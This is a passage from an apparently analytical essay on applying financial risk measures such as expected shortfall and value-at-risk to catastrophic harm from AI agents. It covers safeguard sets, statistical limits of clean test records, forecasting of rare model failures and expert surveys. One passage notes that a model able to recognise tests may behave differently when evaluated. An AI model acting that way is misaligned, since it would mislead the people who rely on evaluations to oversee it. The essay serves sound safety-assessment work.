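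Applying the axiom to lives saved is more controversial. A system that was certain to save 36 lives elsewhere would have an ES of zero, which in banking makes a position acceptable. But the people saved and the people killed may be different people. Someone who rejects that trade can still use ES to compare systems, but can't treat an ES of zero as permission to deploy one.

Some physical safeguards do work like cash, because they are measured in the same unit as the loss and their effect on it is certain. In Eom and Ersal's method, the loss is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of an obstacle, minus a safety margin. Widening the margin by one metre lowers the loss by one metre in every state of the world, so the measured risk falls by the same amount.

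Nagaraj and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists whose simulation appeared above, argue that the safeguards around AI agents lack these advantages, and that harm from agents therefore has no counterpart to capital. They give three reasons.

One problem is that the harms have no common unit. A single session might leak a customer's credentials, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and think that setting one would only hide a value judgement inside a constant. Governments do set such rates. Rheinberger and Treich explain that standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", which the US Environmental Protection Agency put at about $8 million when they wrote. This figure is also a value judgement, but it is published, so people can dispute it.

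Another reason is that safeguards can't replace one another. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, but spare capacity for human review can't restore a deleted database. The effect of a safeguard can also depend on how much of it is already in place, whereas each extra dollar of cash lowers the value-at-risk (VaR) by the same amount. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, extra review lowered the 99% VaR by $4,056 per unit when there was almost no review, but by only $589 per unit when there was already a lot.

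Finance has a milder version of this problem. If a bank's reserve consists of bonds that cost 2% to sell, $100 of bonds covers only $98 of loss. Arduca and Munari (2021), in *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets*, allow for such transaction costs and for limits on what a firm may hold. They have to give up translation invariance, but still define risk as a single number, the lowest cost of a permitted portfolio that makes the position acceptable. So the failure of one-for-one cancellation doesn't by itself rule out measuring risk with a single number.

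The third reason is irreversibility. Nobody can recall a stolen dataset once it has spread, so a reserve held against the theft comes too late. This is the strongest of the three arguments, but Nagaraj and Lee apply it too broadly by including payments that cannot be recovered. A bank that sends $80,000 to a thief has lost the money permanently, yet its capital absorbs the loss as it would a defaulted loan. Capital only has to compensate whoever bears the loss, not undo the event. But compensation for a death goes to somebody other than the victim, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

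Between those extremes, a reserve can still be useful as an incentive. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a firm may have too little capital to pay for a large accident, and that limited liability then weakens its reasons to prevent one. Compulsory insurance restores some of those reasons, partly because the insurer monitors the firm. It would do less to prevent the worst disasters, which might also destroy the courts and insurers.

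### A set of safeguards instead of a number

Nagaraj and Lee's alternative replaces the amount of money that would make a system acceptable with all the combinations of safeguards that would do so. Let m be a list of safeguard levels, X(m) the harm that remains with those safeguards in place, and 𝒜 the collection of harm distributions that the institution is willing to accept. Their risk measure is

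ρ(X) = {m : X(m) belongs to 𝒜}

The value of ρ is a set. In the paper's example, m belongs to this set if financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches each stay within their own tail limit and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is at most 0.1% per episode. Translation invariance does not carry over, but monotonicity does in a natural form, since a system that does more harm of every kind has a smaller set of acceptable safeguards.

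The simulation of the customer operations agent gives an example of such a set. It varies two safeguards, human review and reversibility (measures that undo damage or limit its reach), each from level 0 to 3. The system is unacceptable with both at 0, but 53% of the combinations tested are acceptable. That share falls to 38% against an attacker 1.5 times as strong. If human review is below about level 1, no amount of reversibility is enough, because undoing other transactions can't reverse a final transfer. From a single risk figure, a reader could learn that one combination fails, but not that a whole range of substitutes fails too.

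Putting a price on the safeguards produces a single number again. Nagaraj and Lee do this in a simplified model with three safeguards, where they look for the cheapest acceptable combination. Its cost plays the same role as a bank's capital, because it is the least that the institution must spend to make the system acceptable. This cost is not a coherent risk measure, which would have to double if the exposure doubled. The model assumes that each extra unit of reversibility removes the same proportion of the remaining data exposure, so doubling the exposure would raise the required level of reversibility only from 2.42 to about 3.11.

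The exchange rates also return. In the same solution, loosening the limit on data exposure by one unit saves 0.48 units of cost, and loosening the limit on compliance breaches by one unit saves 0.30. An institution that sets those two limits is trading one kind of harm against the other without having to write down a rate. The set's contribution is to allow an absolute limit, where no saving elsewhere can make up for exceeding it.

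### Can review ever be enough?

Nagaraj and Lee's main result about a single agent, Theorem 1.6, is that if harm that nobody can reverse is frequent and large enough, no amount of review or reversibility will bring the tail risk within the limit. The institution then needs prevention, which means making the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to make irrevocable transfers.

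The proof is short. Split the agent's financial loss into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part. By assumption, review and reversibility can shrink the recoverable part towards zero but have no effect on the catastrophic part. The total loss is therefore never smaller than the catastrophic part, and by monotonicity neither is its ES. If every catastrophic event costs at least θ and the probability of one is p, the formula for an all-or-nothing loss gives

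ES of the total loss ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1−τ))

Nagaraj and Lee set θ at $50,000 and τ at 99%. In the worst attacker model they consider, p is about 0.594% per episode, so the lower bound is $50,000 × 0.594% / 1%, or about $29,700. This exceeds the institution's limit of $2,500, so an engineer could reject the design before simulating it. In their simulation, the lowest achievable ES is about $148,000, because the median catastrophic transfer is $80,000 and some are much larger. The cheapest acceptable design prevents about 99% of the catastrophic class of actions.

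These results all assume that review cannot stop the catastrophic action, but in Nagaraj and Lee's earlier simulation, it can. There, a reviewer who examines a harmful action blocks it with 90% probability, and enough review pushes the probability of an unblocked catastrophe below 0.1%. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of catastrophic actions, the bound shrinks to (1−q) times its original value. Review would have to stop about 92% of them to bring the $29,700 bound below the $2,500 limit, and about 98% to do the same for the simulated $148,000.

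With these numbers, the conclusion still holds when reviewers are imperfect but useful. In the earlier simulation, review alone reduces the probability of an unblocked catastrophe to 0.066% per episode at best. The lower bound is then 50,000 × 0.066, or $3,300, which is still too high, and the simulated ES also levels off above the limit. But the conclusion now depends on how good the reviewers are and how strict the limit is. Slightly better reviewers or a limit of $3,500 would bring the lower bound within the limit, though this might not meet the full requirement.

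What counts as review is also somewhat ambiguous. Nagaraj and Lee classify sending irreversible actions through a separate channel with its own authorization as prevention, but a person in that channel who approves each transfer looks very much like a reviewer. If "review" covers only checks made after the action, the assumption is easy to grant, but the theorem then amounts to little more than the fact that irreversible actions can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee describe the assumption as a claim about how a particular system is built, to be defended case by case.

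Their more persuasive argument for prevention is a simple count, which doesn't depend on review being useless. An agent that handles a million sessions a year, with a 0.066% chance of an unblocked catastrophe in each, causes about 660 irreversible catastrophes a year.

### Is extinction a multiple of smaller losses?

Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity as a change of units. That interpretation is harmless for lives, because counting deaths in thousands just divides the measured risk by a thousand. But the axiom also makes a given chance of eight billion deaths exactly eight million times as bad as the same chance of 1,000 deaths.

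Rheinberger and Treich report two attempts to value losses of this size. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200, which contradicts positive homogeneity. The judge Richard Posner priced human extinction at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each. He inflated the value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but others have argued that even this total is far too small. Multiplying the number of victims by a price per person leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

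It is easy to confuse this dispute with another one, over catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. A measure can have this property and still be positively homogeneous. Sunstein's three imaginary problems illustrate it:

| Problem | Expected deaths | ES of deaths, 95% |
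|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | 4,000 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 400 |
| 200 deaths for certain | 200 | 200 |

Sunstein would give priority to the first problem, and ES also assigns it the higher risk. More generally, no spectral measure assigns a lower risk to the more spread-out of two distributions with the same mean. A society that fears catastrophes can therefore keep the axiom unless it also thinks, like Sunstein, that the harm grows faster than the number of deaths.

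It isn't obvious that society should be averse to catastrophes, because Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that this aversion conflicts with fairness. Suppose two people face independent risks of death. If one has a 20% risk and the other has none, they can't both die. If each has a 10% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers this fairer arrangement is therefore accepting a greater chance of catastrophe and a wider spread in the number of deaths.

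Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 also point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards aversion, and three are mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the opposite. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) is an exception. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of 118 respondents preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to an independent risk for each member, but that a later replication found the reverse.

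These surveys are weak evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of respondents chose the safer programme when the question described lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described deaths. People may also fail to feel the difference between large numbers.

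Keeney's conflict is also much weaker for extinction. His theorem assumes that individual risks are independent, a limitation that Rheinberger and Treich note, whereas extinction happens to everyone at once. Suppose eight billion people each have a 0.1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, about eight million people die. If everyone shares the same fate, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everybody does. Each person faces the same risk either way, so fairness in the distribution of risk gives no reason to prefer the second case. Equality of outcomes would favour it, since outcomes are equal when everyone is dead, but that seems more like an objection to caring only about equality than a reason to accept extinction.

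Catastrophe aversion has problems too. Rheinberger and Treich show that several standard ways of adding up welfare, including the utilitarian one, are indifferent to how deaths are spread. The alternatives that are sensitive to it make the value of a policy depend on people whom the policy doesn't affect, which many scholars find objectionable. Some European regulators nonetheless build catastrophe aversion into their limits on industrial accidents. If a limit has a slope of 2, accidents with at least 100 deaths must be 100 times as rare as those with at least 10, not 10 times. Rheinberger and Treich consider such criteria poorly grounded in theory, and conclude that it is unclear whether society should be averse to catastrophes.

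Someone who agrees with Sunstein can keep positive homogeneity by redefining the loss. For example, if d deaths count as a loss of d to the power 1.2, then 1,000 deaths count as 3,981 units and extinction counts as far more than its proportional share. ES applied to these units satisfies all four axioms, but the losses of separate systems no longer add up to the combined loss. If two systems each kill 1,000 people, their separate losses total 7,962 units, while the combined toll of 2,000 deaths counts as 9,146. Subadditivity would then limit the risk of the 7,962-unit sum, but the harm people care about is the 9,146 units. Alternatively, they can keep counting deaths and use a convex measure, which allows risk to grow faster than the loss but doesn't guarantee subadditivity.

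Majumdar and Pavone say positive homogeneity should arguably hold in any robotics application, which is plausible when an owner or insurer can pay for a machine's worst accident. To choose among the measures that satisfy their axioms, they suggest finding the one that best explains how people evaluate risk in the relevant field. This is a problem for large numbers of deaths, because most of the surveys found that people prefer the more spread-out distribution, and no spectral measure of the death toll can represent that preference. Either those respondents were making a mistake, or they cared about something other than the number of deaths, such as fairness between the victims.

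## How well can the probability of rare, extreme AI harm be estimated?

After an institution decides what counts as a loss, it has to estimate how probable each loss is. Expected shortfall (ES) needs a lot of data even for ordinary losses. In a sample of 1,000 losses, the average uses every loss, but the 99% ES uses only the ten largest. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, the standard error of the average is about 3% of its value, and that of the ES is about 8%.

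There may be no relevant observations of a catastrophe. Suppose a disaster of size θ has a probability of 0.1% per trial, so the 99% ES is 10% of θ. A sample of 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimated ES is zero. If the sample contains two disasters, the estimate is twice the true value. Estimating the average loss instead has the same problem, because nearly all of it also comes from the disaster.

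### What a clean record establishes

If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the probability of harm p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, applies this reasoning to its own false positives. It found none among 20 components, so it reports an upper limit of 13.9% rather than a rate of zero. With none in 54 cases, the limit is 5.4%. By the same formula, supporting a claim that a harm occurs less than once in a million trials requires about three million trials without that harm.

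For an all-or-nothing loss, ES = θ × min(1, p/(1−τ)), so this upper limit on p also sets an upper limit on ES. After 299 clean trials, p could still be as high as 1%, which would make the 99% ES equal to the full loss, so those trials do not lower the upper limit on ES. Lowering it to 10% of the full loss takes about 3,000 clean trials.

Even this assumes that one trial covers the whole period at risk. If an AI agent handles a million sessions a year, keeping the annual probability of a catastrophe below 1% requires a per-session probability below about 1 in 100 million. Testing that directly would take about 300 million sessions without a catastrophe. Software engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, cites a 1993 paper whose title refers to the "infeasibility" of quantifying the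 reliability of life-critical software.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean records, meaning tests that found no harm, are useful for common harms. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other, and calculates how far a clean test of 520 prompts should shift the odds between them. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds shift by a factor of almost 14 towards the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

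A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose a skilled team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by this team to break a model is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But the team has to know that its success rates differ that much, and nobody can measure its success rate on catastrophically unsafe models without having such models to test.

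### Trials that depend on each other

Both the 3/n rule and Kaur's calculation assume independent trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a hidden common cause violates this assumption. An agent can do both steps of a task if a certain condition holds, which has probability r, and neither step if it doesn't. Someone who tests each step separately, under fresh conditions each time, finds a success rate of r for each and might conclude that the whole task succeeds with probability r². The true probability is r, so if r is 1%, the estimate is a hundred times too low.

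Their main result concerns what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an agent must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and it fails all ten tests at each milestone. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the tests, which the tests cannot verify.

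Kaur points out that the dependence between trials is more serious when a model can recognize tests, because a thousand clean trials may show little more than the one policy it follows when tested. Developers also update their models and users find new uses for them, so last year's results may no longer apply.

Published results can make it hard to count the trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results from several developers. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's result counted tasks, each with 30 attempts, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these numbers can directly replace n in the formula. Without a denominator, a reported rate of 0% gives no upper limit.

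### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure these by estimating the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. They either sample many answers to the same query or calculate the probability that the model gives a particular answer. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest of these probabilities among many more queries than they tested.

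The method converts each query's probability p of producing a harmful answer to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score usually falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

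When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

These are good results for such small samples, but the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew their queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a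 factor of about 60.

They explain that the forecast can be too low if the tail curves away from the line, or if the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably include none like it, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the failures.

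Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecast more accurate. In their two main experiments, which involved guarding a password and avoiding traps in a simple maze-like world, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14. The training data must include the rare kinds of input, or something similar to them, so a developer can't train the model to fail predictably under a type of attack they can't imagine.

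*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which avoids extrapolation. The researchers create an unsafe version of a model, sample harmful answers from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in ten million, that answer gets a weight of one millionth. This method can measure very small probabilities with few samples, but only for queries someone has thought to ask. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

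All these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. A harmful answer about chlorine gas may not lead to a poisoning, so these estimates are only one of the factors needed to model the loss.

### Filling in a scenario

Scenario models combine such factors. Chin maps the steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe for six types of risk, but gives no probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe how modellers could add probabilities to such maps. Experts estimate the probability of each step, using a structured procedure that also tests how well calibrated they are. The modellers then combine the estimates by simulation or in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it.

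Dependence between the steps matters here, as it did for the three factors in Nagaraj and Lee's formula. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one attacker in ten is skilled. Skilled attackers have an 80% chance of completing each step, and the others have a 2% chance. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds about 10% of the time. Multiplying the three averages gives about a 0.1% chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the true chance is 5.1%, because the same skilled people tend to succeed at every step. The 99% ES is therefore the full loss, whereas multiplying the averages would put it at about a tenth of that, even though each average is correct.

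Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the data are sparse and the tails are heavy, and want modellers to keep updating their estimates with test results and real incidents. Until there are many incidents, the numbers in these models will come mostly from expert judgement.

### What the forecasters believe

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. They also warn that none of the ten techniques they review is sufficient for catastrophic AI risk.

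The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, first reported on in 2023, was an earlier attempt to improve forecasts through discussion. Its 169 participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", who have a strong record on short-term questions. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

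A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the May and June 2026 wave, in which participants estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under slow and under rapid AI progress.

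Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% probability of such an outcome within five years if nobody took additional precautions.

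| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2100 | 99% ES by 2030, share of full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% | 1% |
| Tournament, domain experts | 0.35% | 12% | 35% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 2% | 8% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Delphi experts, "dangerous capabilities" only (lower threshold) | 21.5% | not asked | 100% |

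The last column treats each catastrophe as all-or-nothing. By 2100, the ES is the full loss for everyone who gave a forecast.

The lower threshold explains part of the gap between the Delphi figures and the others. LEAP's estimates also rise steeply when the threshold falls. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 1% to 5% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

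The Delphi study also has weaknesses that probably push its figures up. Its participants are specialists in AI risk with no particular record as forecasters, some volunteered, and they rated only the risks in their own fields. The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can dominate. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about severity in the tails, and caution that the averages summarize beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

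Forecasters' track records don't show whose estimates of long-term risk are more reliable. When 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. The experts' higher figure is little reason to trust their greater pessimism, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

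*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half the total variation in their forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so asking only one trusted expert would not remove that uncertainty.

### From a probability to a measured risk

Suppose three forecasters agree on the size of a catastrophe but put its probability at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%. The table shows the measured risk as a share of the full loss.

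| Risk measure | p = 0.01% | p = 0.5% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
| ES, 95% | 0.2% | 10% | 100% |
| ES, 99% | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| ES, 99.9% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Value-at-risk (VaR), 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spectral, weights 2u | 0.02% | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| Spectral, weights ½(1−u)^(−1/2) | 1% | 7.1% | 22.4% |

The first two forecasters' probabilities differ by a factor of 50, and so do the 99% ES values calculated from them. Once the probability of a catastrophe is above 1%, further increases don't change the 99% ES. If a developer cut the probability from 10% to 2%, that would be extremely valuable, but the 99% ES would not change.

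Raising the ES level makes this problem worse, because the 99.9% ES stops changing once p reaches 0.1%. To distinguish a 2% probability from a 10% one, a regulator needs a lower level, such as 90% or less. A high level is better for measuring how bad the worst outcomes are. For example, if catastrophes vary in size and have a total probability of 5%, the 99% ES is the average loss from the worst fifth of them.

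Spectral weights are another option. For an all-or-nothing loss, a spectral measure equals θ times the total weight on the worst share p of outcomes. With the weights in the last row, this total is the square root of p. The measure then rises with p until p reaches 1, and an estimate of p that is 100 times too low makes the measured risk only ten times too low. The drawback is that a real hundredfold reduction in probability also reduces the measured risk only tenfold.

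Spectral weights never fall as losses get worse, so multiplying p by ten can multiply the measured risk by at most ten. ES reaches this limit when p is below its threshold, so no spectral measure can be more sensitive to p there. VaR has no such limit, which is why it jumps in the table.

### Checking the estimates against outcomes

Banks backtest their risk models by comparing forecasts with what later happened. Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, summarize a long debate over whether VaR or ES is better suited to backtesting. VaR is "elicitable", meaning that a scoring rule exists under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true VaR. The average is also elicitable, with squared error as the score, but ES on its own is not.

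Suppose loss A is always 50, and loss B is 100 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0. Both have an ES of 50 at the 90% level. If a scoring rule for ES existed, 50 would be the best report for each. It would then also be the best report for a loss chosen from A and B by a coin toss, because the expected score for this mixture is the average of the two expected scores. But the worst 10% of the mixture consists of 2.5% with a loss of 100 and 7.5% with a loss of 50. Its ES is therefore 62.5 rather than 50, so no such scoring rule exists.

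Statisticians later found scoring rules for VaR and ES reported together, which removes much of this objection. Once VaR is known to be v, ES is the ordinary average of

v + max(X − v, 0)/(1−τ)

and an ordinary average can be scored. In the example, A has a VaR of 50 and B has a VaR of 0, so the best pair of reports was never the same for both.

For AI catastrophes, the choice of scoring rule hardly matters, because there are so few outcomes to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the odds that the first forecaster is right, rather than the second, by a factor of only 1.7. Raising them by a factor of 20 would take almost 60 years without a catastrophe, and AI is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Backtesting is much more useful for small, frequent losses, such as an AI agent's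 mistaken payments.

In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo formalized the complaint that a few odd observations can distort an ES estimate. They called an estimate robust if a small change in the data can change it only slightly, and ES is not robust in this sense. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion to an otherwise harmless portfolio raises its 99% ES by about $100 million. If the possible loss is ten times larger, so is the increase. The 99% VaR barely changes in either case. They saw a conflict between robustness and subadditivity. It arises because a robust spectral measure must put no weight on the most extreme outcomes, while a subadditive one must give them at least as much weight as any others.

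One criticism of expected shortfall (ES) is that a single extreme observation can determine the whole result. ES is meant to react to extreme losses, so this is not a flaw if the observation is genuine. Without data, however, the observation is likely to be a scenario that somebody made up, and the criticism is then valid.

Embrechts and colleagues reply that ES is the more robust measure when the uncertainty is about how losses depend on each other. They construct two losses, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose sum is always either ½ or 1½. The VaR of the sum at the 50% level is ½, but it jumps to 1 if the dependence shifts even slightly towards independence, whereas ES changes only gradually. This is a good argument for a bank that knows the distribution of each loss well, but it helps less with AI catastrophes, where those distributions are mostly guesswork.

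### The worst case over a set of forecasts

Even when everyone uses the same risk measure, the result depends on how they combine the forecasts. The average of the three probabilities above is 1.8%, which gives a 99% ES equal to the full loss. The median probability, 0.5%, gives an ES of half the loss. Calculating an ES for each forecaster and averaging the results also gives about half.

When forecasters disagree, the dual representation suggests calculating the ES under each forecaster's probability distribution and using the largest. This combined measure satisfies all four axioms for the same reason that the worst of several expected losses does, and nobody has to decide how much to trust each forecaster. The method is attractive for someone who wants to avoid underestimating a catastrophe.

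Unfortunately, the most extreme forecaster alone then determines the measured risk. In the example, the measured risk is the full loss, and it would still be the full loss if the other two forecasters both changed their answers to zero. In a panel of 272 people, a single careless or strategic answer could set the result, and adding more people could never lower it.

Discarding the highest answer for each loss, an obvious remedy, breaks subadditivity. Suppose one member of a 20-person panel estimates an ES of 100 for loss X, another estimates 100 for loss Y, and all other estimates are zero. Without the highest answer, X and Y each have a measured risk of zero. For X + Y, both members now answer 100, so discarding one answer still leaves a measured risk of 100. VaR breaks subadditivity in the same way, but by ignoring the worst states of the world rather than the highest forecasts.

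Averaging the highest tenth of the answers avoids this. With 20 members, the rule averages the top two answers, so X and Y each have a measured risk of 50 and their sum has a measured risk of 100. The rule is always coherent because it takes the largest average over all groups of two members, and each group's average is a coherent measure. One member with an extreme answer still has some influence, but in a panel of 272 that answer would be one of about 27 averaged.

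An institution could also choose its panel in advance and exclude people with poor judgement. This keeps the measure coherent, but the tournament provides little guidance on whom to exclude, since short-term accuracy didn't predict views on long-term risk. Alternatively, the institution could use a convex measure and subtract a larger penalty from less plausible forecasts. That reduces the influence of extreme views without excluding anyone, but the institution would have to decide how implausible a 5% chance of catastrophe is, which is what the forecasters disagreed about.

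## What happens if the average loss is infinite?

The previous section considered all-or-nothing catastrophes of known size θ, where only the probability was uncertain. For many real disasters the size is uncertain too, and the largest events can be so much bigger than the rest that they dominate the average however rare they are. Some standard models of such losses have an infinite average, which makes expected shortfall (ES) infinite as well.

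### Power-law tails

The simplest model of this kind is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1, it has

P(X > x) = 1/x^α for x ≥ 1

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Each tenfold increase in x divides the probability of exceeding x by 10^α. A loss above 1,000 is therefore 100 times less likely than a loss above 100 if α = 2, but only about three times less likely if α = 0.5. Other power-law distributions behave like this only for large losses, which are the losses that matter here.

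Grouping the losses by size (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) shows when the average is infinite. Losses in each group are ten times larger and 10^α times rarer, so each group contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the average as the one before. These contributions shrink and have a finite total if α is above 1, but if α is 1 or less, they never shrink and the total is infinite.

For α above 1, ES is value-at-risk (VaR) multiplied by α/(α−1). At the 99% confidence level, α = 2 gives a VaR of 10 and an ES of 20, while α = 1.1 gives a VaR of 66 and an ES of 724. When α is 1 or less, ES is infinite at every confidence level.

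If a loss X has an infinite average, its ES is infinite too. Subadditivity then holds only in the sense that infinity is no greater than infinity, and ES can't rank systems with such losses. A system with a loss of 1,000X has the same ES as a system with a loss of X, and so does a system that causes the loss X with a probability of one in a million and otherwise does no harm. Other spectral measures don't help, because they all give the worst outcomes a weight of at least 1 and so are infinite too.

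VaR stays finite when the average loss is infinite. *VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) counts this as a structural advantage because VaR can still rank exposures. With α = 0.5, the 99% VaR is 10,000 for X and 10 million for 1,000X. But it is zero for the one-in-a-million system, so VaR recovers only part of the ranking.

### Delbaen's result

Switching to another coherent measure does not solve the problem. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, proved that no coherent risk measure gives a finite number to every random variable if the probability space is "atomless", meaning that any event can be split into less probable ones. This is true of any model where a loss can take a continuous range of values. The theorem does not apply to models with finitely many states, because every loss in them has a maximum.

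The dual representation gives a quick way to see why. A coherent measure is at least as large as the expected loss under any one model Q on its panel. Suppose we divide the states of the world into events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on under Q, and the loss is 2 in the first event, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, doubling each time. Each of the infinitely many events adds 1 to the expected loss under Q, so the expected loss is infinite, and so is the measured risk. With gains instead of losses, this is the St. Petersburg lottery, a puzzle about why nobody would pay a fortune for a bet with an infinite average payoff. Delbaen's proof is more general because it doesn't start from the dual representation.

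VaR is finite for every loss and satisfies the other three axioms, so, as Delbaen notes, the theorem also shows that VaR can't be subadditive. *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables* (Delbaen, 2009) considers smaller collections of losses. Suppose a collection includes every loss with the same distribution as one of its members, and every loss smaller than one of its members. Then a coherent risk measure can be finite for every loss in the collection only if all those losses have finite averages.

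Delbaen's remedy is to let the measure take the value +∞, which he interprets as a risk that no amount of added capital can make acceptable, something like an uninsurable risk. He rules out −∞, which would mean that a firm could withdraw unlimited capital without endangering itself. Allowing +∞ is a sensible way to reject a single proposal, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between two safeguards if the measured risk is infinite with either of them.

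### When pooling makes things worse

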